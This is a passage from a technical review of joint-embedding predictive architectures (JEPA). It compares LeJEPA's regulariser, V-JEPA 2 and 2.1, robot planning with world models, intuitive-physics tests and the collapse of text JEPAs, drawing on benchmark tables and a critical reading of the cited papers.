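Researchers can tune a model without labels if they can tell from the loss which encoder is better. Balestriero and LeCun ranked runs with different learning rates, training lengths and values of $\lambda$ by final loss and by linear-probe accuracy. The rank correlation was about 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Dividing the loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$ raised the correlation to nearly 0.99.

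The fixed target explains much of this correlation. LeJEPA compares its representations with a distribution that never changes, so losses from different runs are comparable, while each I-JEPA run has its own teacher and its own scale. The 0.99 correlation needs some caution, because the exponent of 0.4 was chosen using accuracy scores, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. However, the same exponent worked across several datasets and networks, so the rule may carry over to new ones.

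The method still has a setting to tune, $\lambda$. Das and Chaudhari object that accuracy varies by up to 7.7 points with $\lambda$, while Balestriero and LeCun describe the results of the same experiment as stable. With eight crops per image, a ResNet-50 scored between 83.1% and 84.3% for every $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.15, but fell to 76.7% at 0.001 and 77.7% at 0.5. With four crops, the score had already fallen to 78.6% at 0.2. The default is therefore safe for the standard set-up, but changing the number of crops may require tuning $\lambda$ again.

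### What SIGReg misses

SIGReg detects total collapse easily but partial collapse poorly. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 vectors with 64 numbers each, confined them to 48 of the 64 possible directions, and then adjusted the vectors to make SIGReg as small as possible. All of these batches passed the test for a Gaussian, as did 90% of those confined to 32 directions.

Random projections can hide missing dimensions. A random direction in 64 dimensions combines all of them, so the variance along it is close to 1 even when a quarter of the dimensions are empty. Das and Chaudhari calculate that this variance differs from 1 by about 0.10, close to the 0.09 that results from sampling only 256 images from a perfect Gaussian. Testing more directions doesn't help, since each has the same weakness, but larger batches do. With 1,024 images, the test detected the batches that used only 48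 dimensions. With LeJEPA's settings, their formula gives an average penalty of about 1.4 for an ordinary batch that uses 48 dimensions, compared with 1.06 for a healthy one and 105 for total collapse.

These batches were designed to be difficult, but the weakness also appears in training. Das and Chaudhari trained a LeJEPA encoder on a set of small photographs and measured the effective rank of its 64-dimensional representations of 10,000 images. It was 22.6 after 40 passes through the training set and 40.0 after 200, while a true Gaussian sample of that size would have an effective rank close to 64.

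*VISReg* (2026), which Balestriero co-wrote, identifies another weakness. The penalty is large when every representation sits at the same point, but its gradient shrinks toward zero as the representations approach that point. If every projection is exactly 0, moving one image's projection slightly left or right changes the penalty by the same amount, so the gradient is zero. VISReg brings back VICReg's variance term to control the scale of the representations and uses random projections only to control the shape of their distribution.

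### Should the target be Gaussian at all?

Das and Chaudhari also argue that LeJEPA's two terms conflict. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the term that pulls crops together favours a link between length and direction because some images are ambiguous. Suppose the crops of a clear photograph disagree in direction by 0.1 and those of a photograph of a half-hidden animal by 0.5. The penalty for each image is the squared length of its vectors times the disagreement. If the clear image's vectors have length 2 and the ambiguous image's have length 1, the total penalty is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Swapping the lengths raises it to 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.1. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter vectors, a pattern they found in trained LeJEPA encoders.

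To test which side of the conflict should take priority, they replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and directions, plus an optional third penalty to make lengths and directions independent. The scores are averages of three runs with a ViT-Base on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Constraint on the representations | Linear probe |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 80.0% |
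| Lengths and directions only | 81.0% |

Enforcing the Gaussian more strictly than SIGReg improved accuracy by about a point, and dropping the part that conflicts with the crops added another. The first gain supports LeJEPA's theory, and the second suggests that real images aren't the worst case it guards against. A refined version of the third method, PolarReg, reached 78.8% on the full ImageNet with a ViT-Large after 400 passes, against 77.0% for VISReg. But its ViT-Base scored 76.7%, still below DINO's 78.2% and iBOT's 79.8%. The vector lengths were also useful in themselves, since the probe correctly classified 91.8% of the images in the tenth with the longest vectors.

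Others have changed the target's shape. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) spreads the representations evenly over a sphere, which removes length altogether.

The trade-off between stability and accuracy also appears outside image benchmarks. *GURU* (2026), a system for automating mission-critical engineering, includes a JEPA that was trained either with only a moving-average teacher or with SIGReg. The moving-average runs tended to collapse and the SIGReg runs were generally stable, but a moving-average model scored best on the downstream task. Someone who can train several models and has labels to choose the best one may still prefer a moving-average teacher. World models such as *LeWorldModel* (2026) have adopted SIGReg. It may not be enough for text, because *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that it prevents collapse but leaves the predictor averaging over the different ways a sentence could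 continue.

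## V-JEPA 2 and planning, 2025–2026: from video features to predicted consequences

LeJEPA removed the moving-average teacher, but Meta's largest JEPAs still have one. V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, has about a billion weights and applies V-JEPA's objective to eleven times as many videos. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) also trained a predictor that takes a robot's actions as input, so that a robot arm could choose its movements by predicting their consequences. LeCun had proposed a similar use for a world model in 2022. Planning also requires different information from the features, because an encoder can recognise actions well and still leave out what a robot needs to grasp a cup.

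### What scaling added

Assran and colleagues started from a ViT-Large trained on V-JEPA's two million videos and made four cumulative changes. After each change, they froze the encoder, trained attentive probes and averaged the probes' accuracy over six tests, three of motion and three of appearance.

| Change | From | To | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training videos | 2 million | 22 million | 1.0 |
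| Weights in the encoder | 300 million | 1 billion | 1.5 |
| Training steps | 90,000 | 252,000 | 0.8 |
| Clips | 16 frames, 256 pixels | 64 frames, 384 pixels | 0.7 |

The average rose by 4.0 points, to 88.2%. Using eleven times as much video added only one of those points, and the gain was mostly on the appearance tests.

Most of the new videos came from YouTube, and Assran and colleagues kept only the scenes that resembled four smaller collections, including Kinetics and Something-Something-v2. A ViT-Large trained on the filtered scenes scored 1.4 points higher than one trained on the unfiltered scenes. Three of the six tests come from the same four collections, so the filter probably helped partly by making the training videos more like the test videos.

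Training the billion-weight encoder on 64-frame clips from the start would have taken about 60 GPU-years. The researchers instead trained on short clips with small frames for the first 240,000 steps and on longer clips with larger frames for only the last 12,000, which cut the GPU time by a factor of 8.4.

The table compares the result with those of other frozen encoders under the same kind of probe. InternVideo2 learned mainly by matching videos to text, and the Perception Encoder by matching images to text.

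| Frozen encoder | Something-Something-v2 | Kinetics-400 | ImageNet | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, ViT-Huge | 74.3% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 77.3% | 87.3% | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| InternVideo2 | 69.7% | 89.4% | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| DINOv2 | 50.7% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 81.1% |
| Perception Encoder | 55.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 82.3% |

Like V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 leads by a wide margin on motion and trails the best image encoders on photographs, though the gap on ImageNet is now one to three points instead of nine. V-JEPA scores higher in this table than in its original paper, probably because the new probe has four transformer layers. Assran and colleagues point out that the encoders were trained on different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

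They also tested anticipation, on Epic-Kitchens-100. The model receives a first-person cooking video that stops one second before the next action, and must name that action from 3,568 labels. The score, recall-at-5, is how often the right action is among the top five guesses, averaged over the kinds of action. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7. The previous best, an 8-billion-weight system built around a language model, scored 27.6. In this test the predictor still runs after training. It estimates the representation of the frame one second ahead, and the probe receives that estimate along with the encoder's output. Accuracy falls when the action is more than a second away.

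### A teacher trained on pixels

The scaling results don't show whether V-JEPA 2 needs its moving teacher. *Rethinking JEPA* reports experiments at Apple with SALT, a two-stage training method. A ViT-Large first learns to predict missing pixels for 80,000 steps, using V-JEPA's block masks. The researchers then freeze it and train a new student to predict its representations for 160,000 steps. The targets never change, so a student that collapses can't bring the loss to zero.

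They trained V-JEPA 2 on the same 3.6 million videos for the same total of 240,000 steps. The compute figures are in the same units and include training the teacher.

| | Something-Something-v2 | Kinetics-400 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, ViT-Large | 68.2% | 83.8% | 1.4 |
| SALT, ViT-Large | 74.9% | 85.4% | 1.2 |
| V-JEPA 2, ViT-Huge | 73.4% | 84.6% | 2.6 |
| SALT, ViT-Huge | 75.4% | 86.0% | 1.5 |

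SALT scores higher in every comparison, but the 6.7-point gap in the first pair looks too large. Moving from ViT-Large to ViT-Huge raised V-JEPA 2's motion score by 5.2 points on Apple's videos and by 0.3 on Meta's own data. The settings probably didn't suit the smaller baseline, so the two-point gap between the larger models is a better estimate of the gain from using a frozen teacher.

The students, which learned to predict their teachers' features, also scored higher than the teachers, which had learned to predict pixels. This is some of the best evidence that representations can be better training targets than pixels, even when the representations were learned by predicting pixels. It isn't a clean comparison, though, because the student trained for twice as many steps as the teacher.

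The teacher can be much smaller than the student. With a teacher of 300 million weights, a student with one billion scored 76.2% on Something-Something-v2, and a student with two billion scored 76.1%. Because the target is fixed, the student's loss also tracks its accuracy, as LeJEPA's loss does. Across checkpoints that shared a teacher, the loss explained 95% of the variation in accuracy.

Moving targets can also cause problems later in training. *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports that when a video JEPA was trained further to specialise it in people, the targets drifted and the patch-level features collapsed without warning. Anchoring the patch-level targets to a frozen copy of the starting network prevented this.

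In separate work, five of the Apple researchers behind SALT changed the predictor's input instead of the teacher. *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, lets the predictor of an I-JEPA attend to the words of the image's caption. If a block hides half a sofa, the visible part may not show whether a dog is lying there, but the caption might mention one. The caption thus supplies some of the information represented by LeCun's variable $z$, which stands for whatever the visible part leaves undetermined. Huang and colleagues report better and more stable training, and better results than contrastive methods that also learn from captions. However, the method needs captions, and they only help the predictor with what they mention.

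### Features for each patch

Recognising an action takes one label per clip, but a robot also needs to know where things are, and V-JEPA 2's patch vectors were poor at this. With a linear layer on each frozen patch vector, V-JEPA 2's ViT-Large scored 22.2 on ADE20K, which tests labelling every pixel in a scene. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the loss, which covers only the hidden tokens.

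The predictor outputs a vector for every token, visible or hidden, but V-JEPA 2's loss ignores the visible ones. Nothing then forces a visible token to describe its own patch, and the encoder can use it to collect information about the whole scene, which helps with the hidden ones. Mur-Labadia and colleagues added a loss on the visible tokens, with the weight

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_i}},$$

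where $d_i$ is the distance from token $i$ to the nearest hidden token. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token next to a hidden block has a weight of 0.5, and one four patches away has 0.25.

The first five rows below are for a ViT-Large, and each adds one change to the row above. In the depth test, the model estimates how far away each point in a room is, and a lower score is better.

| | ImageNet | Something-Something-v2 | Depth error | ADE20K |
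|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 82.2% | 72.8% | 0.682 | 22.2 |
| Loss on visible tokens | 72.6% | 62.5% | 0.474 | 33.8 |
| Loss at four layers of the encoder | 80.8% | 72.1% | 0.463 | 38.6 |
| 142 million images in place of ImageNet | 81.6% | 72.6% | 0.418 | 40.8 |
| Separate input layers for images and video | 81.6% | 72.6% | 0.415 | 41.4 |
| Two billion weights | 84.8% | 76.1% | 0.365 | 47.1 |
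| Final phase on larger inputs | 85.5% | 77.7% | 0.307 | 47.9 |

The loss on visible tokens improved the patch features a lot but lowered accuracy by ten points on both classification tests. Predicting a token already in the predictor's input is easy, and Mur-Labadia and colleagues suspect that the network does it partly by copying. Applying both losses at three intermediate layers as well as the last one recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

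DINOv3, which Meta trained on images, is the natural comparison for patch features. All the encoders below are frozen.

| | Weights | Something-Something-v2 | ImageNet | Depth error | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, ViT-H+ | 0.8 billion | 69.8% | 87.9% | 0.352 | 54.8 |
| DINOv3, largest | 7 billion | 70.1% | 88.4% | 0.309 | 55.9 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 77.3% | 85.1% | 0.642 | 24.4 |
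| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1 billion | 76.9% | 84.8% | 0.350 | 47.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2 billion | 77.7% | 85.5% | 0.307 | 47.9 |

In a model with a billion weights, the new recipe nearly doubles the ADE20K score and almost halves the depth error, while losing less than half a point on the two classification tests. V-JEPA 2.1 matches DINOv3 on depth and is well ahead on motion, although DINOv3's motion scores come from a different probe. It still trails DINOv3 by seven or eight points on labelling regions and by about three on ImageNet.

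Bardes and colleagues had suspected that V-JEPA trailed on ImageNet because its videos were less varied than internet images. V-JEPA 2.1 partly tests this, since it learns from the same 142 million images used to train DINOv2. These images raised the ViT-Large's ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points. With a billion weights, V-JEPA 2.1 scores 84.8% and DINOv2 86.1%, so image variety seems to explain only part of the gap.

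V-JEPA 2.1's better patch features barely improved results on video question answering. When the researchers connected each encoder to the same language model with 8 billion weights and trained both on the same data, V-JEPA 2.1 averaged 57.9 on seven video question-answering tests and V-JEPA 2 averaged 57.8.

### Adding actions

V-JEPA 2 learns what tends to happen in videos, but it has no input for a robot's actions. Assran and colleagues added one in a second training stage and called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". This stage used under 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings include failed attempts, and the training used no information about what each person was trying to do.

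1. Freeze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and throw away its predictor.
2. Take a four-second clip at four frames per second, and encode each of the 16 frames separately. Each frame becomes a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each.
3. Record the state of the robot's hand at each frame as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next.
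4. Train a new predictor, a transformer with about 300 million weights, to estimate the next frame's vectors from the frames, states and actions so far. The loss is the average absolute error, as in V-JEPA.
5. Also make the predictor run two steps ahead by feeding its own first prediction back in, and train on the error of the second. This gives it practice at working from imperfect input.

The encoder can't collapse at this stage because it is frozen. Nothing is masked, and the predictor always estimates the future from the past. Bardes and colleagues had found that training V-JEPA's encoder this way gave worse features.

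To use the model, someone gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as the arm holding the cup. Let $z_k$ be the representation of the current frame, $s_k$ the state of the hand and $z_g$ the representation of the goal picture. For any sequence of actions $\hat a_{1:T}$, the planner computes the energy

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \| P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \|_1,$$

which is the distance between the outcome the predictor expects and the goal. It searches for the actions with the lowest energy using the cross-entropy method. This draws 800 random candidates from a bell curve, scores them, keeps the best, and shifts and narrows the curve to fit them. After ten rounds, the centre of the curve is the plan. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

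Replanning makes up for inaccurate predictions. In one test, the correct move was 10 centimetres to one side, but the energy was lowest at about 5 centimetres in that direction. An arm that covers half the remaining distance at each step still gets within 2 centimetres of the target after three steps. In three trials of moving to a position, the arm always ended less than 4 centimetres from the target.

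### Success rates on real arms

The researchers ran the model on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded robot actions. Octo had trained on more than a million recordings from other robots, and they then fine-tuned it on all of Droid. Each score is an average over both labs, with ten trials per task in each.

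| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at placing the box than at just grasping it, even though placing it requires grasping it first. This may be because grasping used one goal picture, while placing used three, which showed the object in the hand, then near its destination, then in position. The planner switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. A person chose these intermediate goals, which an upper level would choose in LeCun's hierarchy.

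The other comparison was with Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion weights that the researchers fine-tuned on Droid to take actions as input. Each planning step took four minutes for Cosmos with 80 candidates and 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC with 800. In the one lab where they compared the two, Cosmos reached positions in 80% of trials but never grasped the cup or placed either object, while V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. The difference in speed shows a practical benefit of predicting representations, since a planner must make thousands of predictions and doesn't need to display them. The success rates are weaker evidence about accuracy, because Cosmos searched a tenth as many candidates.

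Assran and colleagues list several limits. The model isn't given the camera's position, and the robot's base is often out of view, so the model must infer which direction in the image is forward. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Errors build up when the predictor runs many steps on its own output, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The planner also needs an image of the goal, which people rarely have for a task they could describe in a sentence.

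Mur-Labadia and colleagues repeated the cup tasks with V-JEPA 2.1 as the frozen encoder. Grasping succeeded in seven trials out of ten, compared with six for V-JEPA 2, and in eight when the robot planned eight steps ahead. Reaching and placing didn't change. The 20% improvement in grasping reported in the abstract is two extra successes in ten trials, which could easily be luck. More interestingly, V-JEPA 2 got worse when it planned further ahead while V-JEPA 2.1 got better, which suggests that the improved patch features make long predictions more reliable.

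### Small world models trained from scratch

V-JEPA 2-AC depends on an encoder trained on more than a million hours of video. *LeWorldModel* (March 2026) instead trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels. It has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one GPU. The encoder turns each frame into a single vector of 192 numbers, and the predictor estimates the next frame's vector from the past vectors and the action. The loss is the squared prediction error plus SIGReg, with no teacher and no stop-gradient.

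LeWorldModel plans the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC but much faster, because it represents each frame as one vector instead of a grid of vectors. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier world model that predicts the patch vectors of a frozen DINOv2. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into position, LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM and had a success rate 18% higher than PLDM, the most similar earlier method, which uses a seven-term loss. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions.

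LeWorldModel did worst on the easiest task, moving a dot between two rooms, where both competing methods beat it. The researchers suspect SIGReg is the cause, because the dot's position takes only two numbers to describe but SIGReg pushes the encoder to spread its output over all 192 dimensions. This is a drawback of deciding in advance what the representations should look like, and Das and Chaudhari found a milder version of it on photographs.

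The researchers also say that the method plans only over short horizons, and an independent implementation had the same limitation. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) wrote the architecture from scratch and trained it on 737,134 frames of the game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, including on games it hadn't trained on. Given a picture of a nearby goal, it moved Mario to within two and five pixels of the target in two tests. When the goal was further into the level, Mario couldn't reliably jump over the first major obstacle.

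The failure makes sense given how the planner works, though one person's project on a different task doesn't refute the paper. The planner chooses actions whose predicted outcome looks closest to the goal picture. When the goal is far off, every outcome within reach may be about equally far from it, so the distances don't show that jumping now is better than standing still. The planner can then fail even if its predictions are good.

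*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by having the model learn which actions are plausible as well as what they lead to. The model has about 17 million weights and adds a second output to the same network. In training, the researchers mix a recorded action $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $(1-s)\epsilon + sA$, where $s$ is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to output the difference $A - \epsilon$. This technique is called flow matching. To act, the model starts from pure noise and follows the differences it predicts to an action.

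Different noise inputs can produce different actions. If the recordings show people going through either of two doors, the model can produce both routes, whereas a network trained with squared error would average them and head for the wall in between. The planner samples candidate actions from this learned distribution, predicts where each leads, and adjusts them by gradient descent to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal.

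| | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on ten simulated tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| Tasks with a lot of contact between objects | 28.6% | 89.7% |
| Four tasks with the goal 100 steps away | 10.9% | 46.2% |
| Plans per second | 1.6 | 52.5 |

Much of this gain comes from imitation. On four tasks, LeWAM succeeded 86.7% of the time when it carried out its first sampled actions without planning. Planning raised the success rate further, by 14.7 points on Push-T. LeWorldModel searched for its actions randomly, so the table mostly compares planning with a good first guess to planning without one. Even with a good first guess, LeWAM failed more than half the time when the goal was 100 steps away.

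The recorded actions also help prevent collapse. When Fu and colleagues removed SIGReg from both models, a linear probe could still recover most of the information about the positions of the objects and the arm from LeWAM, but none from LeWorldModel. Actions come from the recordings rather than from the encoder, so they are a fixed target, as pixels are. Removing SIGReg still hurt planning, lowering success on Push-T by 25.3 points.

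The results on real robots were much weaker. Fu and colleagues ran three tasks with 30 trials each, and LeWAM chose its actions directly without planning.

| | Successes in 90 trials |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy (imitation only) | 35 |
| LeWAM with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 32 |
| LeWAM | 30 |
| π0.5 (a large pre-trained robot model) | 26 |

These differences are too small to rank the methods, but they suggest that predicting future representations during training gave no clear advantage over plain imitation, and that an encoder trained from scratch on the robot's own recordings did about as well as V-JEPA 2.1.

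A different world model from the same month is also called LeWAM. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that the model's representations leave out visual details that don't affect the task. The model has yet to work with real-world data, where such details are far more common, and its planner is slow.

### Is prediction error a sign of physical understanding?

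If a model has learned how objects behave, its predictions should be worse for events that can't happen. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA this way, using a method from developmental psychology called violation of expectation. The model receives two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. It passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video. On three sets of such videos, IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel, they report significantly larger errors for the impossible ones. They conclude that a network can acquire some intuitive physics from ordinary video without any built-in knowledge of objects. *Rethinking JEPA* finds the same effect in SALT and V-JEPA 2.

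*LeWorldModel* includes a similar test. The model's prediction error jumped when an object teleported in three simulated environments, while a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

Later tests have been less favourable. On 2,048 pairs from GRASP, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, which is about chance. Further training on video raised it to 55.6%, and training that also used physical measurements over time raised it to 57.8%. The V-JEPA result is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, which also used GRASP. One likely reason for the difference is that the score depends on details such as how much of the video the model receives before predicting.

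The videos in IntPhys were simple and not very realistic. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder set with detailed scenes, shadows, objects passing behind one another and sometimes a moving camera. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen features from three sources to tell the possible videos from the impossible ones, always testing on new scenes.

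| Features | Possible or impossible? (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.9% |
| VideoMAE2, which predicts pixels | 49.2% |
| Simple statistics such as colour and change between frames | 50.0% |

Only V-JEPA 2 scores above chance, and only slightly. Without the versions of the videos that had changed colours and brightness, it scored 54.8%. Its lead over pixel prediction may also depend on the probe, as it did for ImageNet. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) also used videos from IntPhys 2, with a probe that attends across time. V-JEPA 2 scored 78.4% and the original VideoMAE 76.5%. All the scores in that paper are multiples of 1/51, so the test set probably had 51 items and the two encoders differ by one item. V-JEPA 2.1 scored only 60.8%, despite its better patch features.

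The classifiers show what the features contain, but not whether the model's prediction error is higher for impossible events. To test this, Hristov and colleagues rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole, and in each case made one version where the ball stops at platform height and one where it keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further only over the hole. V-JEPA 2's error was higher for stopping in both cases, so it tracked the ball's motion and picked out the impossible event only over the hole.

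They then used separate clips to choose an error threshold and flagged any clip above it as impossible. This method classified 53.9% of clips correctly, but it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one with the platform.

The error also changes for reasons unrelated to physics. On videos of colliding objects, repeating a single frame for the whole clip raised the average error, even though nothing moved. Unfamiliarity probably does not explain the increase, since a quarter of V-JEPA 2's training samples were photographs repeated as still clips. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

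Planning requires less of the prediction error, because a planner starts from one picture and only has to rank actions by their outcomes. Hristov and colleagues found that pairing the same frames with wrong actions raised the error in LeWorldModel and two other action-conditioned models, so the predictions do depend on the action. Colour changes also raised the error in these models, which could mislead a planner if the goal picture was taken in different light.

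## Masked text, 2026: why the image recipe fails on words

LeCun argues for predicting representations because an encoder can then leave out whatever it can't predict, such as the movement of leaves. In a sentence, the hard part to predict is often the word itself, which usually matters. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (July 2026), Dinh and Vo argue that this is why the JEPA recipe has not become a standard way to train text encoders. They built a text version of I-JEPA, and it collapsed in every run they report. But data2vec matched a word-predicting model on text in 2022 with a similar objective, so unpredictable words can't be the whole explanation.

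### The average of two words

Suppose the hidden word in "She ordered a cup of ___" is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee". The teacher processes the full sentence and represents the hidden position as (1, 0) for tea and (0, 1) for coffee. The predictor has to output a single vector. Under squared error the best choice is the conditional mean, as in the argument about BYOL in the first section:

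$$g^*(z_C, p_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[z_T \mid z_C, p_j\big],$$

where $z_C$ is the representation of the visible words, $p_j$ marks the hidden position and $z_T$ is the teacher's vector there. In the example the mean is (0.5, 0.5). Its squared distance from either word is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and no predictor can do better.

In general, the loss of any predictor $g$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|g - z_T\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g - g^*\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z_T \mid z_C, p_j)\big].$$

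Better predictors shrink the first part. The second part is the spread of the plausible targets around their mean, and nothing can reduce it while the encoders stay the same. Dinh and Vo prove that if $m$ completions each have a probability of at least $\alpha$, and their vectors are at least $\Delta$ apart, the variance is at least $\alpha^2 m(m-1)\Delta^2/2$. For tea and coffee, $m=2$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\Delta^2=2$, so the bound is exactly 0.5. For eight equally likely words with perpendicular vectors of length one, it is 0.875.

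But training also changes the encoders. If the encoder gives tea and coffee the same vector, the unavoidable loss falls from 0.5 to zero, and the representation no longer distinguishes the two drinks. The stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because the teacher slowly follows the student.

BERT can give tea and coffee a probability of 0.5 each, so it doesn't have to average them. Its loss also has an unavoidable part, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the context doesn't determine which drink she ordered. But its targets are fixed vocabulary entries, so merging the two words inside the encoder doesn't lower the loss.

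Hidden image patches are also ambiguous, but Dinh and Vo argue that the visible patches around them narrow the options to similar ones. For example, the average of several plausible grass patches is still a reasonable description of grass.

### What the average still contains

The point (0.5, 0.5) matches neither word, which would be a serious problem for a network that had to write the sentence, but an encoder only has to learn from the target, and the average can preserve the odds. If the context makes tea 90% likely, the mean becomes (0.9, 0.1). If each word has its own perpendicular vector, the conditional mean is the list of probabilities that BERT would output. Real representations have about a thousand numbers for tens of thousands of words, so some mixtures will look alike, but averaging alone doesn't explain a total failure. The incentive to merge words is the more serious part of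 the argument.

The proofs don't show that this incentive is specific to text, because they make different assumptions about the teacher. The image proof shows that a collapsed context encoder is penalized, but it assumes that the teacher's outputs keep varying from image to image. The text proof shows that an encoder can merge inputs and still reach zero loss, but it allows the teacher to merge them too. Either assumption could apply to either kind of data. I-JEPA's loss, for example, is also zero if both of its encoders are constant. Experiments are needed to determine whether text is more prone to collapse.

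### A text model beside an image model

Dinh and Vo trained an I-JEPA on photographs and a close text equivalent on sentences from C4, a large collection of web pages. Both models used a teacher rate of 0.996, a squared-error loss and the same learning-rate schedule over 15 passes through the data. They held out a tenth of each dataset for measurement.

They estimated how much the context reveals about the target by testing how well the context's representation identifies its own target among 2,048 candidates, which limits the estimate to about 7.6 nats (11 bits). They also tracked the effective rank, the average cosine similarity between representations of different inputs, and the spread of plausible targets for a given context.

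| | Image model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 100,000 sentences |
| Encoder | ViT-Huge | BERT-Large (24 layers) |
| Hidden part | four large blocks | one to five spans of one to five tokens |
| Information about the target | rises steadily | below 0.35 nats throughout |
| Effective rank | settles between 4.7 and 4.85 | 4.66 early on, 1.57 after collapse |
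| Cosine similarity between inputs | stays clearly below 1 | rises to about 1 |
| Spread of targets at step 9,340 | 0.0059 | 0.0116 |
| Spread of targets late in training | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |

The text model broke down at step 9,340 of about 21,000. Its loss on held-out sentences rose sharply, and the rank of its representations later fell until nearly all of them pointed in the same direction. The spread of targets also fell, which fits the prediction that an encoder can remove ambiguity by merging the alternatives. Five more text runs, each on a fresh sample of 100,000 sentences, also ended with a rank near 1.

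Dinh and Vo conclude that ambiguity caused the collapse, since the information estimate levelled off thousands of steps before the rank fell. The five repeat runs make this doubtful. Their cosine similarity was close to 1 for almost all of training, and their rank was very low for the first five passes. The representations had hardly spread out to begin with, so the low information could be a symptom of collapse.

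The comparison with images is weaker still. Dinh and Vo's image model had an effective rank below 5, which is poor for a network whose vectors have 1,280 numbers, and their text model had almost the same rank before it broke down. The image model also had very little training, with Assran and colleagues' ViT-Huge processing nearly 300 times as many images. Dinh and Vo don't report a classification score for the image model.

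They also measured the spread of targets differently for each model. For text, they filled the gap with 16 alternative completions from a trained masked-word model. For images, they added noise to the pixels of the same photograph. A noisy photograph of a dog still shows that dog, so adding noise doesn't capture the uncertainty about what a hidden block contains. By these measures, images would probably show a smaller spread even if hidden blocks were as ambiguous as hidden words.

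In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether the features were useful by training several encoders on three million sentences, freezing them, and evaluating them on judging film reviews (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and finding passages relevant to a claim (FEVER). Barlow Twins is a view-matching method that, like VICReg, penalises redundancy between the numbers in a representation.

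| Training method | IMDB (chance: 50%) | SNLI (chance: 33%) | FEVER retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, predicting masked words | 81.9% | 59.7% | 14.4 |
| Barlow Twins, both views masked | 64.3% | 45.6% | 0 |
| VICReg, both views masked | 63.1% | 43.9% | 0 |
| BYOL, both views masked | 50.2% | 34.3% | 0 |
| BYOL, some words replaced in one view | 61.8% | 44.0% | 0 |
| Text JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% | 0 |

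The text JEPA learned nothing that these tests could detect. The two BYOL rows are the best evidence that ambiguity matters. BYOL failed when both views had gaps but did much better when one view was the original sentence and the other had 15–20% of its words swapped for plausible substitutes. But a pre-trained BERT chose the substitutes, so this version of BYOL benefited indirectly from word prediction. Barlow Twins and VICReg have explicit penalties against collapse and still scored about 17 to 19 points below BERT on film reviews, so avoiding collapse isn't enough to make a good text encoder.

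### Why data2vec didn't collapse

data2vec and data2vec 2.0 both roughly tied with RoBERTa on GLUE without any loss on the words. If squared error on ambiguous words were enough to cause collapse, data2vec 2.0 should have collapsed. The recipes differ in several other ways.

| | Dinh and Vo's text JEPA | data2vec | data2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 100,000 sentences; 3 million for the transfer tests | books and Wikipedia | books and Wikipedia |
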